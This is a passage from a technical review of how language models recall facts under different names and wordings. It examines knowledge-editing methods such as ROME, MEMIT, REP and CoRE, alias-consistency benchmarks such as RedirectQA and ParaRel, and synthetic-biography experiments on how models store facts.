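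None of these studies swaps hidden states between two names in the same language. A direct test would replace the vector for "Slovenia" with the one from the end of "the Republic of Slovenia", then ask the model for the country's capital, currency and continent. Vectors for "Croatia" and "Bank of Slovenia" could serve as controls to check that the answers depend on the country and not on the type of entity or the last word. If the answers stayed the same only with the vector from "the Republic of Slovenia", the low similarity between the keys would matter much less for recall.

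### Failures that arise after the name

Interventions can also show where a failure occurs. If a model gives the correct fact under one wording but not another, the problem may lie somewhere other than the subject's vector.

*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) describes a small model that had learned facts about countries from statements but couldn't produce them when the prompt was in the form of a list. Copying in the country's vector from a successful run restored none of the answers at any layer. Copying the vector from the position where the answer begins restored about 95% in the earliest layers. A vector from the end of "The weather today is" worked just as well in those layers, even though it contains nothing about the country or the fact. The list prompt apparently identified the country but lacked a signal to produce the fact.

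A model can also fail after it has found the answer. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) reports that a multilingual model often reached the right answer in English around layer 21 but failed to give it in the language of the question. Its accuracy was 21.3% on the factual questions and 56.1% when the prompt asked it only to translate the answers. When the model fails at this late stage, it has identified the subject and recalled the fact, so bringing the vectors for the two names closer together wouldn't help.

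Timing is another possible cause. Cárdenas Piepereit describes work by Biran and others (2024) on questions with an unstated step, such as "What is the capital of the country where Luka Dončić was born?" The model has to identify Slovenia before it can look up the capital. Copying a vector from a later layer back into an earlier one corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers, which suggests that the model often found the unstated entity too late to use it. Similarly, the vector for a long or rare alias of Slovenia might identify the country only after the layers that supply the capital.

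## Whether an edited fact survives a change of phrasing

Editing methods usually compute an edit from a single name for the subject, so the edit may not take effect under another name. After Yan and colleagues edited facts in Llama-2, the model almost always gave the new answer when the subject's usual name was used, but only about 60% of the time when an alias was used.

### How ROME changes one layer

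ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) comes from Meng and colleagues, who built it to test their view of the down-projection matrix as a table of keys and values. It changes that matrix in one layer and leaves the rest of the model alone. Suppose the aim is to move Slovenia from Europe to Antarctica. ROME takes three steps:

1. Compute the key $k_*$ for "Slovenia", averaged over random preceding text.
2. Search for a new layer output $v_*$ that makes "Antarctica" the likely answer when it replaces the layer's usual output at the last subject token. A penalty limits changes to how the model continues "Slovenia is a", so that it still treats Slovenia as a country.
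3. Change the matrix so that $k_*$ returns $v_*$, while disturbing what it returns for other keys as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution. Writing $W$ for the down-projection matrix before the edit and $\hat{W}$ for the matrix after it,

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}}{k_*^{T} C^{-1} k_*}$$

The inverse of $C$ appears because ROME minimises the edit's effect on keys from ordinary text. This inverse shifts the edit towards directions in which those keys usually have small components.

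To find out what the edit does to another phrasing, multiply both matrices by that phrasing's key $k$ and subtract:

$$\hat{W}k - Wk = (v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{k_*^{T} C^{-1} k}{k_*^{T} C^{-1} k_*}$$

The bracket is the full change that the edit makes at the original key. The fraction is the normalised whitened similarity of $k$ to $k_*$, or $p$ for short. So another phrasing receives the full change multiplied by $p$:

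- If $p = 1$, it receives the whole change. The usual name scores exactly 1 on average over the random texts from step 1, because $k_*$ is the average of its keys there.
- If $p = 0.4$, it receives 40% of the change, in the same direction.
- If $p = 0$, it receives nothing, and the layer returns what it returned before the edit.

A negative $p$ would push the output away from the new answer.

The edit adds to the layer's output but doesn't delete the old fact. Yan and colleagues describe it as a patch over the original knowledge. If the key for "Republic of Slovenia" had a similarity of 0, the layer would contribute as much to the answer "Europe" under that name as it did before the edit.

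MEMIT, a later method from the same group, can insert many facts at once and spreads each edit over several layers. For a single fact, its update formula still makes the change at another key in each layer $p$ times the change at the original key. But editing one layer also alters the keys in the layers above it, so the total effect no longer depends on one similarity score.

### How much of the change an alias needs

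A model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and the gap between two logits determines how probable one token is relative to the other. If only two tokens are plausible and one has a logit higher by $\epsilon$, that token's probability is $1/(1 + e^{-\epsilon})$. A probability of 90% therefore needs a gap of $\ln 9$, about 2.20. (Yan and colleagues give 2.30, which is $\ln 10$ and corresponds to 90.9%.) If more than two tokens are plausible, the gap has to be larger.

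They use such gaps to state what an edit needs in order to be robust and specific. Let $\epsilon_1$ be the old answer's lead before the edit, $\epsilon_2$ the lead that the new answer should have afterwards, and $S$ the amount by which the full change moves the gap between them. In terms of the normalised score, the robustness condition is

$$p\,S > \epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2 \quad \text{for every phrasing of the subject}$$

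The specificity condition covers other subjects. If such a subject's correct answer leads the new answer by $\epsilon_3$, and the full change would move that gap by $S'$, then

$$p\,S' < \epsilon_3 \quad \text{for every unrelated key}$$

Suppose that "Europe" leads "Antarctica" by 3 before the edit and the full change moves the gap by 10.

| Similarity $p$ | Shift | After the edit | Probability of "Antarctica" against "Europe" |
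|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | "Antarctica" leads by 7 | 99.9% |
| 0.4 | 4 | "Antarctica" leads by 1 | 73% |
| 0 | 0 | "Europe" leads by 3 | 5% |

In this example, any alias with a similarity above 0.3 gives the new answer. Doubling the strength of the edit would lower that threshold to 0.15, but it would also halve the similarity at which an unrelated subject starts to give the wrong answer. A stronger edit can therefore fix the problem only if aliases have reliably higher similarity than other subjects. The close match between "Michael Jordan" and a passage ending in "Kobe" is a reason to doubt that they do.

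The main simplification is that Yan and colleagues assume a single direct path from the edited layer to the output, through one attention layer, and ignore all the other attention and MLP layers in between. They argue that this path is the most immediate and deserves particular attention. In practice they edit an early layer, and Geva and colleagues found that later layers keep adding attributes at the subject's last token. With those layers included, 40% of the change at the edited layer could produce much more or much less than 40% of the effect on the logits. The conditions help show why similarity matters, but they can't predict the similarity at which a real edit fails.

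The two numerical bounds they derive also differ in strength. On the direct path, an alias below the lower bound must fail, and one above it can still fail if the new value points in an unhelpful direction. The upper bound allows for the worst case, so an unrelated subject can exceed it and still keep its correct answer. Since they never calculate either bound for a real edit, the measured similarities can't strictly show that a model violates either bound.

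### Success rates under other phrasings

The tests of actual answers don't depend on these assumptions. Yan and colleagues edited 400 facts, one at a time, in three models with about 7 billion parameters. They counted an edit as successful if the new answer became the model's top prediction. The facts came from CounterFact and from ZsRE, a collection of factual questions. These are the success rates for ROME, in percent:

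| Model and dataset | Original prompt | Subject rephrased | Subject shuffled | 512 irrelevant tokens first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, CounterFact | 100.0 | 61.0 | 13.0 | 89.8 |
| Mistral, CounterFact | 99.9 | 71.1 | 14.6 | 94.6 |
| Qwen2, CounterFact | 99.6 | 63.2 | 20.0 | 94.1 |
| Llama-2, ZsRE | 92.1 | 44.4 | 4.7 | 68.2 |
| Mistral, ZsRE | 97.2 | 49.2 | 4.2 | 77.2 |
| Qwen2, ZsRE | 98.3 | 53.8 | 11.0 | 76.8 |

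A second set of altered prompts gave results within about two points of these. In every row, irrelevant text does the least damage and shuffling does the most. Shuffled names aren't real aliases, so the rates for rephrased subjects matter more, even if some of the rephrases were loose.

On CounterFact, MEMIT scored 12 to 13 points higher than ROME on rephrased subjects in all three models, reaching 73.3% in Llama-2. One possible reason is that an alias whose key is far from the original in one layer may be closer in another. But MEMIT also lowered locality, the share of related but different facts that an edit leaves intact, by about five points, as one would expect from any edit that affects more prompts.

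Dissimilar keys can't explain all the failures. ROME's success rate in Llama-2 was also only 63.8% when the prompt reworded the question. Words after the name don't affect its key, and the success rate stayed near 90% even with a long irrelevant passage before the name. So much of the loss from rewording a question probably arises later, when the model uses the relation to extract an answer from the subject's vector. Some of the loss from rephrasing a subject may arise at that step too.

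Meng and colleagues had earlier reported much higher success rates for ROME on reworded prompts, 96.4% in GPT-2 XL and 99.1% in GPT-J. They counted an edit as successful if the new answer was more probable than the old one, even if a third answer was more probable than both. The models also differ, so the gap between 96.4% and 63.8% doesn't show that ROME works less well in newer models.

### Why most rephrased edits still work

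Most aliases in Llama-2 had a key similarity below 0.4, yet 61% of the edits worked under an alias. One likely reason is that edits are stronger than the original name requires. In the worked example, the full change was more than three times the size needed to overturn the old answer, so 40% of it was enough. Consistent with this explanation, Yan and colleagues found that the value vectors ROME inserts are much longer than the ones they replace.

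Liu and colleagues provide some further evidence of a surplus. They added random noise to the inserted value in Qwen2.5-7B and measured how much they could add before accuracy on the original prompts fell below a threshold such as 90%. For single facts, the noise could reach a length of about 92.9 on average. When one value had to encode several facts about the same subject, the limit fell to 23.3. However, random noise mostly points in directions that don't affect the answer, while low similarity shrinks the useful part of the change, so an edit that tolerates a lot of noise could still fail at a similarity of 0.4.

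Another possible reason is that the edit acts at every token, while the similarity scores describe only the last one. An alias such as "Slovenia, the Alpine republic" begins with the usual name. The key at "ia" is the same as it is for the usual name, so the layer makes the full change there, and attention can carry the result to the end of the prompt. The edit would still work even if the key at "republic" had almost no similarity to the original.

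This could also help explain why shuffled names do much worse than aliases, even though both usually score below 0.4. A shuffled name seldom contains the original name. It may also fail to lead later layers to any entity, which would leave them less to extract an answer from.

Deciding between these explanations would require knowing both the similarity and the edit's outcome for each alias. Yan and colleagues measured similarity on 100 facts and success on a separate set of 400, and did not compare the two for individual names. If success went from rare to common at a particular similarity, that would strongly support their account. Frequent success at near-zero similarity would suggest that the edit affects the answer through other tokens.

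### Moving the keys together

The repair that Yan and colleagues propose, Robust Edit Pathway (REP), works on the keys and keeps the editing method as it is. It places a small trained network, an adapter, just before the down-projection:

$$\hat{k} = k + g(k)\,f(k)$$

Here $f(k)$ is a correction to the key and $g(k)$ is a gate that controls, for each token, whether to apply it. They train the adapter on five rephrased, five shuffled and five displaced versions of the subject. Training increases the whitened similarity between the keys of these versions and $k_*$, while a second term keeps $k_*$ from moving. Training never uses the new answer.

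They found that the adapter could raise its training score just by making the keys longer, so they scaled the keys to a fixed length when computing the score. According to the transfer formula, longer keys would help little because they increase the old output $Wk$ by the same factor as the edit. The training score also uses the absolute value of the similarity. As written, it rewards a strongly negative similarity as much as a strongly positive one, even though a negative similarity would push the model away from the new answer.

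With the adapter, ROME's success rate in Llama-2 rose from 61.0% to 88.0% on the aliases used in training. On new aliases it rose from 62.6% to 75.5%, about half the gain. For shuffled names, success rose to 59.9% on the orders used in training but only to 28.7% on new ones. REP helps most when someone can list the aliases in advance, and in that case a simpler option is to repeat the edit for each alias. Yan and colleagues don't compare REP with that option.

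The paper reports that REP preserves specificity, changing locality by less than 1.6 points. This is about right for Llama-2 on CounterFact, where the largest drop was 1.6, but not for the other models. The table shows results for ROME and a related method, EMMET, which had the largest drop in Llama-2.

| Model (CounterFact) | Method | Success on new rephrases, before → after REP | Locality, before → after REP |
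|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | ROME | 62.6 → 75.5 | 96.1 → 94.6 |
| Llama-2 | EMMET | 60.9 → 82.9 | 93.8 → 92.2 |
| Mistral | ROME | 71.8 → 84.8 | 94.1 → 92.8 |
| Mistral | EMMET | 73.5 → 90.2 | 92.5 → 89.9 |
| Qwen2 | ROME | 62.7 → 75.6 | 95.6 → 91.0 |
| Qwen2 | EMMET | 70.5 → 89.2 | 92.5 → 76.4 |

In Qwen2 with EMMET, the share of related facts that the edit damaged roughly tripled, from 7.5% to 23.6%. With MEMIT, locality in the same model fell by 8.5 points. EMMET's success on new shuffled names in Qwen2 also rose from 30.0% to 87.1%, which suggests that the gate was opening for a wide range of strings, including the names of other subjects. Yan and colleagues used the same gate threshold in all their experiments. A stricter one might protect Qwen2 better, but would probably reduce robustness.

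On ZsRE, REP barely changed locality in Llama-2 and Mistral, and the largest drop in Qwen2 was six points. Meng and colleagues had already warned that ZsRE's usual locality check is insensitive, so these small changes don't rule out greater damage to other facts. The check's questions come from a huge range of facts, while an edit is most likely to damage facts about similar subjects.

### Related text before the subject

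The irrelevant passages in these tests are unrelated to the edited fact, but in a real conversation the earlier text is often about the same topic. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for this situation called CHED (Contextual Hop Editing Dataset), which pairs 21,782 facts from CounterFact with short sentences to place before the prompt.

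For example, suppose an edit changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer. Some of the sentences mention Jordan, basketball or soccer directly. Others mention an entity linked to one of these in Wikidata, a public database of facts. Linked entities include Magic Johnson and FIBA, the international basketball federation. The researchers chose linked entities that were rare and closely related to the fact, because common words such as "English" had little effect on edits. A language model then wrote sentences of at most 20 words that mentioned them.

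They counted an edit as successful only if the model's next 50 tokens contained the new answer and never mentioned the old one. These are the results for 1,000 edits in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in percent:

| Text before the prompt | MEMIT | CoRE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9 | 92.4 |
| Mentions the subject | 86.4 | 89.0 |
| Mentions the old answer | 46.4 | 55.4 |
| Mentions the new answer | 93.6 | 95.1 |
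| Mentions something linked to the subject | 82.2 | 89.0 |
| Mentions something linked to the old answer | 72.7 | 83.1 |
| Mentions something linked to the new answer | 88.0 | 93.2 |

Adding a sentence that mentions the old answer before the prompt cuts MEMIT's success rate by almost half. Some of this drop may come from the strict scoring, since a model is more likely to mention basketball when the preceding text does, even if the edit about Jordan worked. The indirect sentences, such as one about FIBA that never mentions basketball by name, are a fairer test. Mistral-7B-Instruct showed similar drops.

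The content of the text matters more than its presence. In a separate test with a 10-token window, MEMIT succeeded in 86.5% of cases after sentences linked to the old answer and in 92.4% after random ones. When the researchers presented the linked sentences as user messages, success fell to 73.9%. They suggest that models trained for conversation give more weight to what users write.

The failures probably don't come mainly from changes to the subject's key. Park and colleagues found that the linked word got the most attention of any word in the preceding sentence far more often than chance would predict. In one of their examples, the old answer, "Apple", becomes more likely in the later layers after a sentence about the iPhone. This suggests that the surrounding text brings back the old answer after the model has processed the subject, which a more stable key wouldn't prevent.

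Their editing method, CoRE (Context Robust Editing), builds on MEMIT and makes two changes to how it finds the new value. MEMIT computes the value with bland preceding text that starts with words like "The" or "Therefore". CoRE uses text containing the subject, the old answer and the new answer. It also adds a penalty on differences between the hidden states $h_i$ and $h_j$ that result from different preceding texts:

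$$L_{\text{prefix}} = \frac{\lambda}{LD} \sum_{l} \sum_{i<j} \lVert h_i^{l} - h_j^{l} \rVert^2$$

where $L$ is the number of layers compared, $D$ is the length of a hidden state and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

CoRE raised the success rate in Llama-3 from 72.7% to 83.1% when the prompt came after sentences linked to the old answer. The more varied text accounts for 7.4 of those 10.4 points and the penalty for the other 3.0. In Mistral, the penalty contributed more than the text did. Scores for unrelated facts and general ability hardly changed. CoRE didn't use aliases in training or testing, so its gains aren't evidence that an edit is more likely to work when the subject is given another name.

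*SUIT* (2025) reports higher averages on CHED, with 93.7% for its own method and 91.0% for the earlier AlphaEdit, compared with 74.5% for MEMIT. These figures aren't directly comparable with the ones above. When the text mentioned the old answer, MEMIT scored 73.6% in *SUIT* but 46.4% in the original study, so the two studies probably scored answers or set up the edits differently.

### Tests with real aliases and new kinds of prompt

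*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark of about 5,000 edits with questions about what else should change or stay the same. One of its six tests, subject aliasing, refers to the edited subject by another name. After an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, for example, the model should name the same sibling for "Prince Roger Nelson". In another test, the model has to name the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records. This is a harder form of the same problem because the prompt describes Prince without naming him, so the model must identify him before the edit can help.

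The three editing methods that Cohen and colleagues tested did poorly on most of the six criteria. Simply putting the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, gave the best results. This approach doesn't depend on a match between stored keys, and the model can apply the fact to any name it connects with the subject.

*The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) still uses the alias test, with the same Prince example. Park and Jo ran the test on 100 edits to well-known subjects, in both masked diffusion models and ordinary ones. They warn against comparing the scores directly, because the benchmark scores related questions only for edits that worked. Between 18 and 99 of the 100 edits worked, depending on the model and method, so a method could fail on 82 edits and still get a high alias score from the other 18.

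In another 2026 study, Liu and colleagues edited several facts about each subject as plain statements, then asked about them in the form of instructions to the model, keeping the subject's name the same. MEMIT's success rate on these prompts was 50.5% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 35.9% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. MEMIT-Merge, which finds one value for all the facts about a subject, reached about 75% in both. Their method, RoSE (Robust Same-subject Editing), reached 86.7% and 87.3%.

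RoSE differs from MEMIT-Merge in two ways. It computes the new value from several forms of the prompt, and it replaces $C$ with the identity matrix. With that replacement, the share of a single edit that reaches another key becomes

$$\frac{k_* \cdot k}{k_* \cdot k_*}$$

This is the cosine similarity of the two keys multiplied by the ratio of their lengths. For keys of equal length, the cosines measured in Qwen2.5-7B imply that about 90% of the change carries over when the same name appears in another form of prompt, and about 4% when the subject is different. But around half would carry over from "iPhone 11" to "iPhone 16". RoSE lowered the locality score by only about half a point compared with MEMIT-Merge, though harm is most likely for closely related subjects like these.

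It isn't clear whether removing $C$ would help with aliases, because that depends on the ordinary cosine between the keys of two names for the same subject, which Liu and colleagues didn't measure.

### Why an edit is a poor model of a learned fact

ROME attaches one value to one key in one layer, so the edit works for another name for the subject only if that name's key in that layer is similar enough to the original. Ordinary training changes weights throughout the model, using texts that may name Slovenia in many ways. It can therefore attach the fact to several names' keys or teach the model to connect the names in later layers.

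An edit also has to override an answer the model already gives. Under an alias with low similarity, the old answer keeps most of its support and the new one gets little. A fact the model learns for the first time may have no strong competing answer, so a weak signal could be enough. If an edit fails because the alias still leads to "Europe", the model had already connected the original fact with that alias, despite the dissimilar keys. Yan and colleagues report how often rephrased prompts gave the new answer but not how often they gave the old one, so the number of such cases is unknown.

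A model trained on a single statement of a fact can fail to apply it to other phrasings, even without ROME. Meng and colleagues also fine-tuned one layer of GPT-2 XL on each new fact, limiting how far the weights could move. The new answer was more probable than the old one for 99.1% of the original prompts but only 48.7% of the reworded ones. Without the limit, success on reworded prompts rose to 87.9%, but the share of similar subjects with correct answers fell from 78.1% before any edit to 40.4%.

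More variety during editing seems to help with phrasings that the edit didn't include. Training REP on five rephrases improved results on five others, and more varied preceding text made CoRE's edits more reliable on CHED's separately written sentences. Both methods still use far less variety than a well-known fact has in a training corpus. The 61% success rate for rephrased subjects in Llama-2 is for a new fact inserted under one name in place of an established answer, so it is probably a poor guide to how often the model recalls its existing facts under an alias.

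## Whether answers stay the same when the subject is named differently

A model often fails to give a fact it learned in ordinary training when the question uses another name for the subject. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked Pythia-12B, an open 12-billion-parameter model, thousands of questions, once with the subject's usual name and once with an alias. Of the questions the model answered correctly with the usual name, it answered only about 60% correctly with the alias.

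### How RedirectQA changes only the name

That result came from a pilot, which led Nishida and colleagues to build a larger dataset called RedirectQA. They took its aliases from Wikipedia redirects, pages that forward readers from one title to another. For example, "NYT" redirects to "The New York Times", so they treated the article's title as the usual name and "NYT" as an alias. Wikipedia labels many redirects by category, such as initialisms, birth names or misspellings. Some redirects aren't aliases (a book's title may lead to its author), so the researchers chose 33 categories that clearly contain other names for the same thing.

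They matched these names with facts from Wikidata that cover 16 relations, such as a person's occupation. The dataset has 14,672 facts and 15,888 aliases, so most facts have only one alias. The questions in each pair share the same fact, wording and accepted answers, and differ only in the subject's name. For example, "What is David Guetta's occupation?" becomes "What is Jack Back's occupation?", using one of the musician's pseudonyms. Pythia-12B answers "DJ" to the first and "actor" to the second.

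A pair counts as consistent if the model gets both questions right or both wrong, even if the two wrong answers differ. Two wrong answers count because the test measures whether the name affects the model's access to the fact. If the model fails under both names, it may not have learned the fact, in which case the alias made no difference. But a model that had learned none of the facts would be perfectly consistent, so an overall consistency score is not very informative by itself. Nishida and colleagues therefore report results separately for pairs where the model answers correctly under the usual name.

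The pilot shows how much this matters. It used 14,489 pairs based on PopQA, an existing set of factual questions:

| Pythia-12B | Usual name right | Usual name wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Alias right | 4,285 | 608 |
| Alias wrong | 2,821 | 6,775 |

The answer changed between right and wrong in 23.7% of pairs. But almost half of all pairs counted as consistent because both answers were wrong. Among the 7,106 pairs with a right answer under the usual name, the answer under the alias was wrong in 39.7%.

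The model clearly treats the two names as related, however. It was right in 49% of pairs under the usual name and 34% under the alias. If these results were independent, about half of the pairs would have been inconsistent, roughly twice the observed share. Some of this agreement may arise only because certain questions are easy to guess under any name.

The 60% success rate is close to the 61% that Yan and colleagues found for edited facts under rephrased names. This is probably a coincidence, since the models, the aliases and the scoring all differed.

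### Which names change the answer

Nishida and colleagues tested 13 models on the full dataset. Ten were from the Pythia, OpenSciRef and OLMo 2 families, with 0.4 to 32 billion parameters, and the others were Qwen3-30B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o-mini. All of them changed some answers when only the name changed, and the type of name made a clear difference:

| Type of alias | Example | Number | Consistency |
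|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling variant | "Nicolas Sarközy" for Nicolas Sarkozy | 4,928 | highest |
| Common error | "Christian Ronaldo" for Cristiano Ronaldo | 2,884 | usually in between |
| Alternative name or abbreviation | "Stevland Hardaway Judkins" for Stevie Wonder | 8,667 | lowest |

Some aliases belong to more than one type. Models had particular trouble with initialisms such as "NYT". They did better with long names than with most other aliases, possibly because long names often keep some of the words in the usual name. Within a family, larger models tended to be more consistent, but there were exceptions. The pattern was much the same with a second wording of each question.

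Some failures may come from ambiguity. The alternative names include 977 surnames and 395 given names, and a surname alone could refer to many people. The researchers removed any alias that matched the English label of an entity in Wikidata, but other people may still share the surname, so an answer marked wrong could be right for one of them. Spelling variants rarely have this problem, so ambiguity may explain part of the gap between the types of alternative name.

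A model does not always recall a fact best under the title that Wikipedia's editors chose for the subject. Pythia-12B wrongly gave baseball as the sport of José García Castro but correctly gave soccer for "Pepillo II", another name for the same man. It might have learned the fact mainly from texts that use the nickname, or it might have guessed a sport from the sound of each name. In 608 pairs in the pilot, about 4% of the total, the alias led to a correct answer but the usual name did not.

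The only commercial model in the study was the July 2024 version of GPT-4o-mini, so the results don't show how often today's leading models fail in this way.

### Common names and common entities

A model might answer less well when given an alias because that name was rare in its training data. To test this, Nishida and colleagues counted names in the training data of the ten models from the Pythia, OpenSciRef and OLMo 2 families, using software that links each mention to a Wikipedia entity. For each name, they recorded the surface frequency, which is how often the entity appears under that exact name, and the entity frequency, which is how often it appears under any name.

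These counts can help distinguish two ways of storing facts. If a model stored facts separately under each name, only the surface frequency should matter, so the many mentions of "Pelé" wouldn't help it answer a question that uses his full name, "Edson Arantes do Nascimento". If the names share some knowledge, those mentions would help.

In all ten models, accuracy tended to be higher for more common entities and for more common names. Since common entities also tend to have common names, the researchers then computed partial correlations, which measure how closely accuracy tracks one frequency after accounting for the other. For example, a partial correlation can show whether a model tends to do better on one of two equally common names when that name belongs to a more common entity.

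| Model | Usual names: entity frequency | Usual names: surface frequency | Aliases: entity frequency | Aliases: surface frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 0.148 | −0.009 | 0.146 | 0.064 |
| OpenSciRef-1.7B | 0.125 | 0.000 | 0.151 | 0.033 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.182 | −0.069 | 0.125 | 0.084 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.127 | −0.010 | 0.120 | 0.106 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.102 | 0.010 | 0.106 | 0.111 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.113 | −0.032 | 0.065 | 0.114 |

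Entity frequency had a positive effect for aliases in every model, even after accounting for the alias's own frequency. This held when the researchers kept only aliases that occurred more than ten times. They conclude that models don't memorise the facts about an entity separately for each name.

For usual names, surface frequency added almost nothing. This is weaker evidence of sharing than it looks, because most mentions of an entity probably use its usual name. The counts for the name and the entity would then be nearly equal, and their effects would be hard to separate. The results for aliases are more informative.

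For aliases in OLMo 2, entity frequency matters more than the alias's own frequency in the 1B model but less in the 32B model. So larger models may not share more knowledge between names, although Pythia doesn't show this shift with size.

These correlations are all small. Even before the adjustment, the strongest was 0.244, which accounts for about 6% of the variation in accuracy. They also don't establish that frequency affects accuracy, because nobody changed how often a name appeared and then retrained the model. Facts about common entities may be easier to guess, and texts may state those facts more often under every name. Either would raise accuracy under an alias even if no information is shared between the names.

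Errors in counting could produce the same result. If the linking software misses many mentions of an unusual alias, its count poorly measures the alias's true frequency. Entity frequency could then appear to explain some of what the alias's true frequency would have explained. The analysis of Pythia also covers only 4,284 of the dataset's 30,560 names, because it includes a name only if the software found both the entity and that exact name at least once.

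Nishida and colleagues also asked Pythia-12B whether two names refer to the same entity, as in "Is NYT an initialism for The New York Times?" It accepted only 33% of the true pairs and rejected 71% of the false ones, for an average accuracy of 52%, barely better than guessing. Its accuracy was similar for initialisms and long names, although the factual answers were much less consistent for initialisms. The model may have linked many names and still done badly on this test, since a base model like Pythia isn't trained to answer yes/no questions.

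### Rewording the question and keeping the name

Research on inconsistent answers began mostly with changes to the question's wording. ParaRel, a benchmark that Elazar and others published in 2021, has several wordings of each fact and measures how often a model's answers agree. Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, removed duplicate and ambiguous entries from it, which left 21,830 facts, and tested newer models:

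| Model | Agreement between wordings | Right under the standard wording | Right under every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| LLaMA-65B | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Atlas-base | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.42 |

Making LLaMA nine times larger raised agreement by only 0.04. Atlas-base, which looks up passages in Wikipedia before answering, did slightly better with just 330 million parameters.

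ParaRel's agreement scores aren't comparable with RedirectQA's. ParaRel compares the answers themselves, so two different wrong answers count as inconsistent and the same wrong answer twice counts as consistent. The models also had to choose from a fixed list of answers for each relation.

ParaRel shows that answers can change even when the subject's representation doesn't. In one example, a model completes "passed away in" with Edinburgh for the painter Anne Redpath, but completes "life ended in" with London. Both prompts start with her name, so in a left-to-right model like LLaMA the hidden states at "Redpath" are identical. The difference must arise later, when the model processes the relation or produces the answer.

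Some alias failures could arise at the same stages. If the vector for an alias identifies the subject a little less clearly, questions the model already handles poorly may be the first to fail. Testing several names and several wordings on the same facts could separate the effect of the name from the effect of the wording. RedirectQA has two wordings for every name, but Nishida and colleagues used the second to check their results and don't report how often changing the wording alone changed the answer.

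Another complication is that some names contain the answer. Hagström and colleagues point to facts such as "Nokia N9 produced by Nokia", where a model can copy the answer from the name. With an alias that omitted "Nokia", the model might answer wrongly even if it recognised the phone.

### Paraphrases trained to change the answer

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, trained a model to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but lead other models to answer it wrongly. A separate language model checked the meaning. They counted a failure only if the model had answered the original question correctly. These are the failure rates on PopQA for their 3-billion-parameter paraphraser:

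| Model answering | One paraphrase | At least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 37.6% | 82.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5% | 80.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.3% | 60.8% |
| GPT-5 | 8.3% | 17.6% |

Ordinary users would cause far fewer failures, because the training rewarded paraphrases that produced errors. The check that paraphrases keep the same meaning is also imperfect. GPT-5's much lower failure rates suggest that stronger models can be more robust, but DeepSeek-V3 did worse than the smallest model when given a single paraphrase.

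The paraphraser had instructions to leave the entities unchanged, so this mainly tests wording. Yu and colleagues examined a few of the failures in Qwen2.5-3B. At each layer, they converted the hidden state into probabilities for the next token and compared the first token of the right answer with that of the wrong one. In one case, the later layers increasingly favored the right answer, "Greek", when the model was given the original question. Two paraphrases shifted the late layers towards "film" and "English" instead. In another case, "unknown" replaced "Spanish" in a similar way.

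These examples show when the wrong answer becomes visible, but the error may have begun much earlier. A paraphrase could weaken information about the subject or the relation in an early layer, yet the effect on the answer might appear only near the end. Reading early layers through the output vocabulary is also unreliable, as Geva and colleagues noted about their own use of the method. Copying hidden states from the original run into the paraphrased one would better show where the two runs first differ in a way that affects the answer.

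Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on their paraphrases, paired with the right answers. On new questions from the same source, the share it answered correctly under every paraphrase rose from 6.1% to 16.9%, while the share it answered correctly under at least one fell from 38.3% to 35.4%. Training on varied wording therefore seems to have helped the model recall what it already knew more reliably, without teaching it much more.

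### Learning a fact in one wording and recalling it in another

Nobody can be sure which wordings of a fact a model trained on ordinary web text has seen. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by inventing 100,000 people. Each person had a unique full name and six attributes, including a birth date, a university and an employer. The researchers wrote six-sentence biographies from templates and trained small models on them from scratch. They then fine-tuned each model on questions about half of the people and tested it on the other half, for whom it had seen only biographies.

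A model trained on one biography per person could reproduce the text almost perfectly, but it correctly answered only 9.7% of the questions about the second group. A model trained on five differently worded biographies per person, with the sentences in varying order, correctly answered 96.6%. With one biography per person, a larger model with 682 million parameters still did very poorly after 1,350 passes over the data.

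To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes to predict each attribute from hidden states at different points in a biography. The last column below shows how often a probe could predict the first token of the employer's name from the hidden state just after the person's name, before the text mentioned any attributes.

| Biographies per person | Questions answered correctly | Employer predicted just after the name |
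|---|---|---|
| One | 9.7% | 1.2% |
| Five wordings, sentences in the same order | 41% | 5.5% |
| One wording, sentences in five orders | 70% | 97.0% |
| Five wordings, sentences in varying order | 96.6% | 99.9% |

With a single biography, the probe could predict the employer only at the point where the text was about to state it. The model had apparently linked the employer to the preceding sentences, such as the one about the university, rather than to the person, so it could not retrieve the employer from the name alone. Changing the order of the sentences breaks that link, because then only the name always comes before the employer.

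The hidden state at a subject's name may not contain the facts that a model has memorised about the subject. Whether it does depends on how the training text presents those facts. Even if the vectors for two names matched perfectly, that wouldn't help the model recall a fact it had never attached to either name.

In the basic biographies, the person's full name appears once and later sentences use a pronoun, as in "She had a professional role at Meta Platforms." When Allen-Zhu and Li replaced every pronoun with the full name in the five-wording data, the probe's accuracy for the employer rose from 5.5% to 98.1%. The model was much less likely to link a fact to the name when the text stated it about "she". This may suggest that facts learned under an alias also transfer poorly to the usual name. But an alias usually has a fixed meaning of its own, unlike a pronoun, which gets its meaning from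 the surrounding text. Pronouns also caused little trouble once the sentences varied in order.

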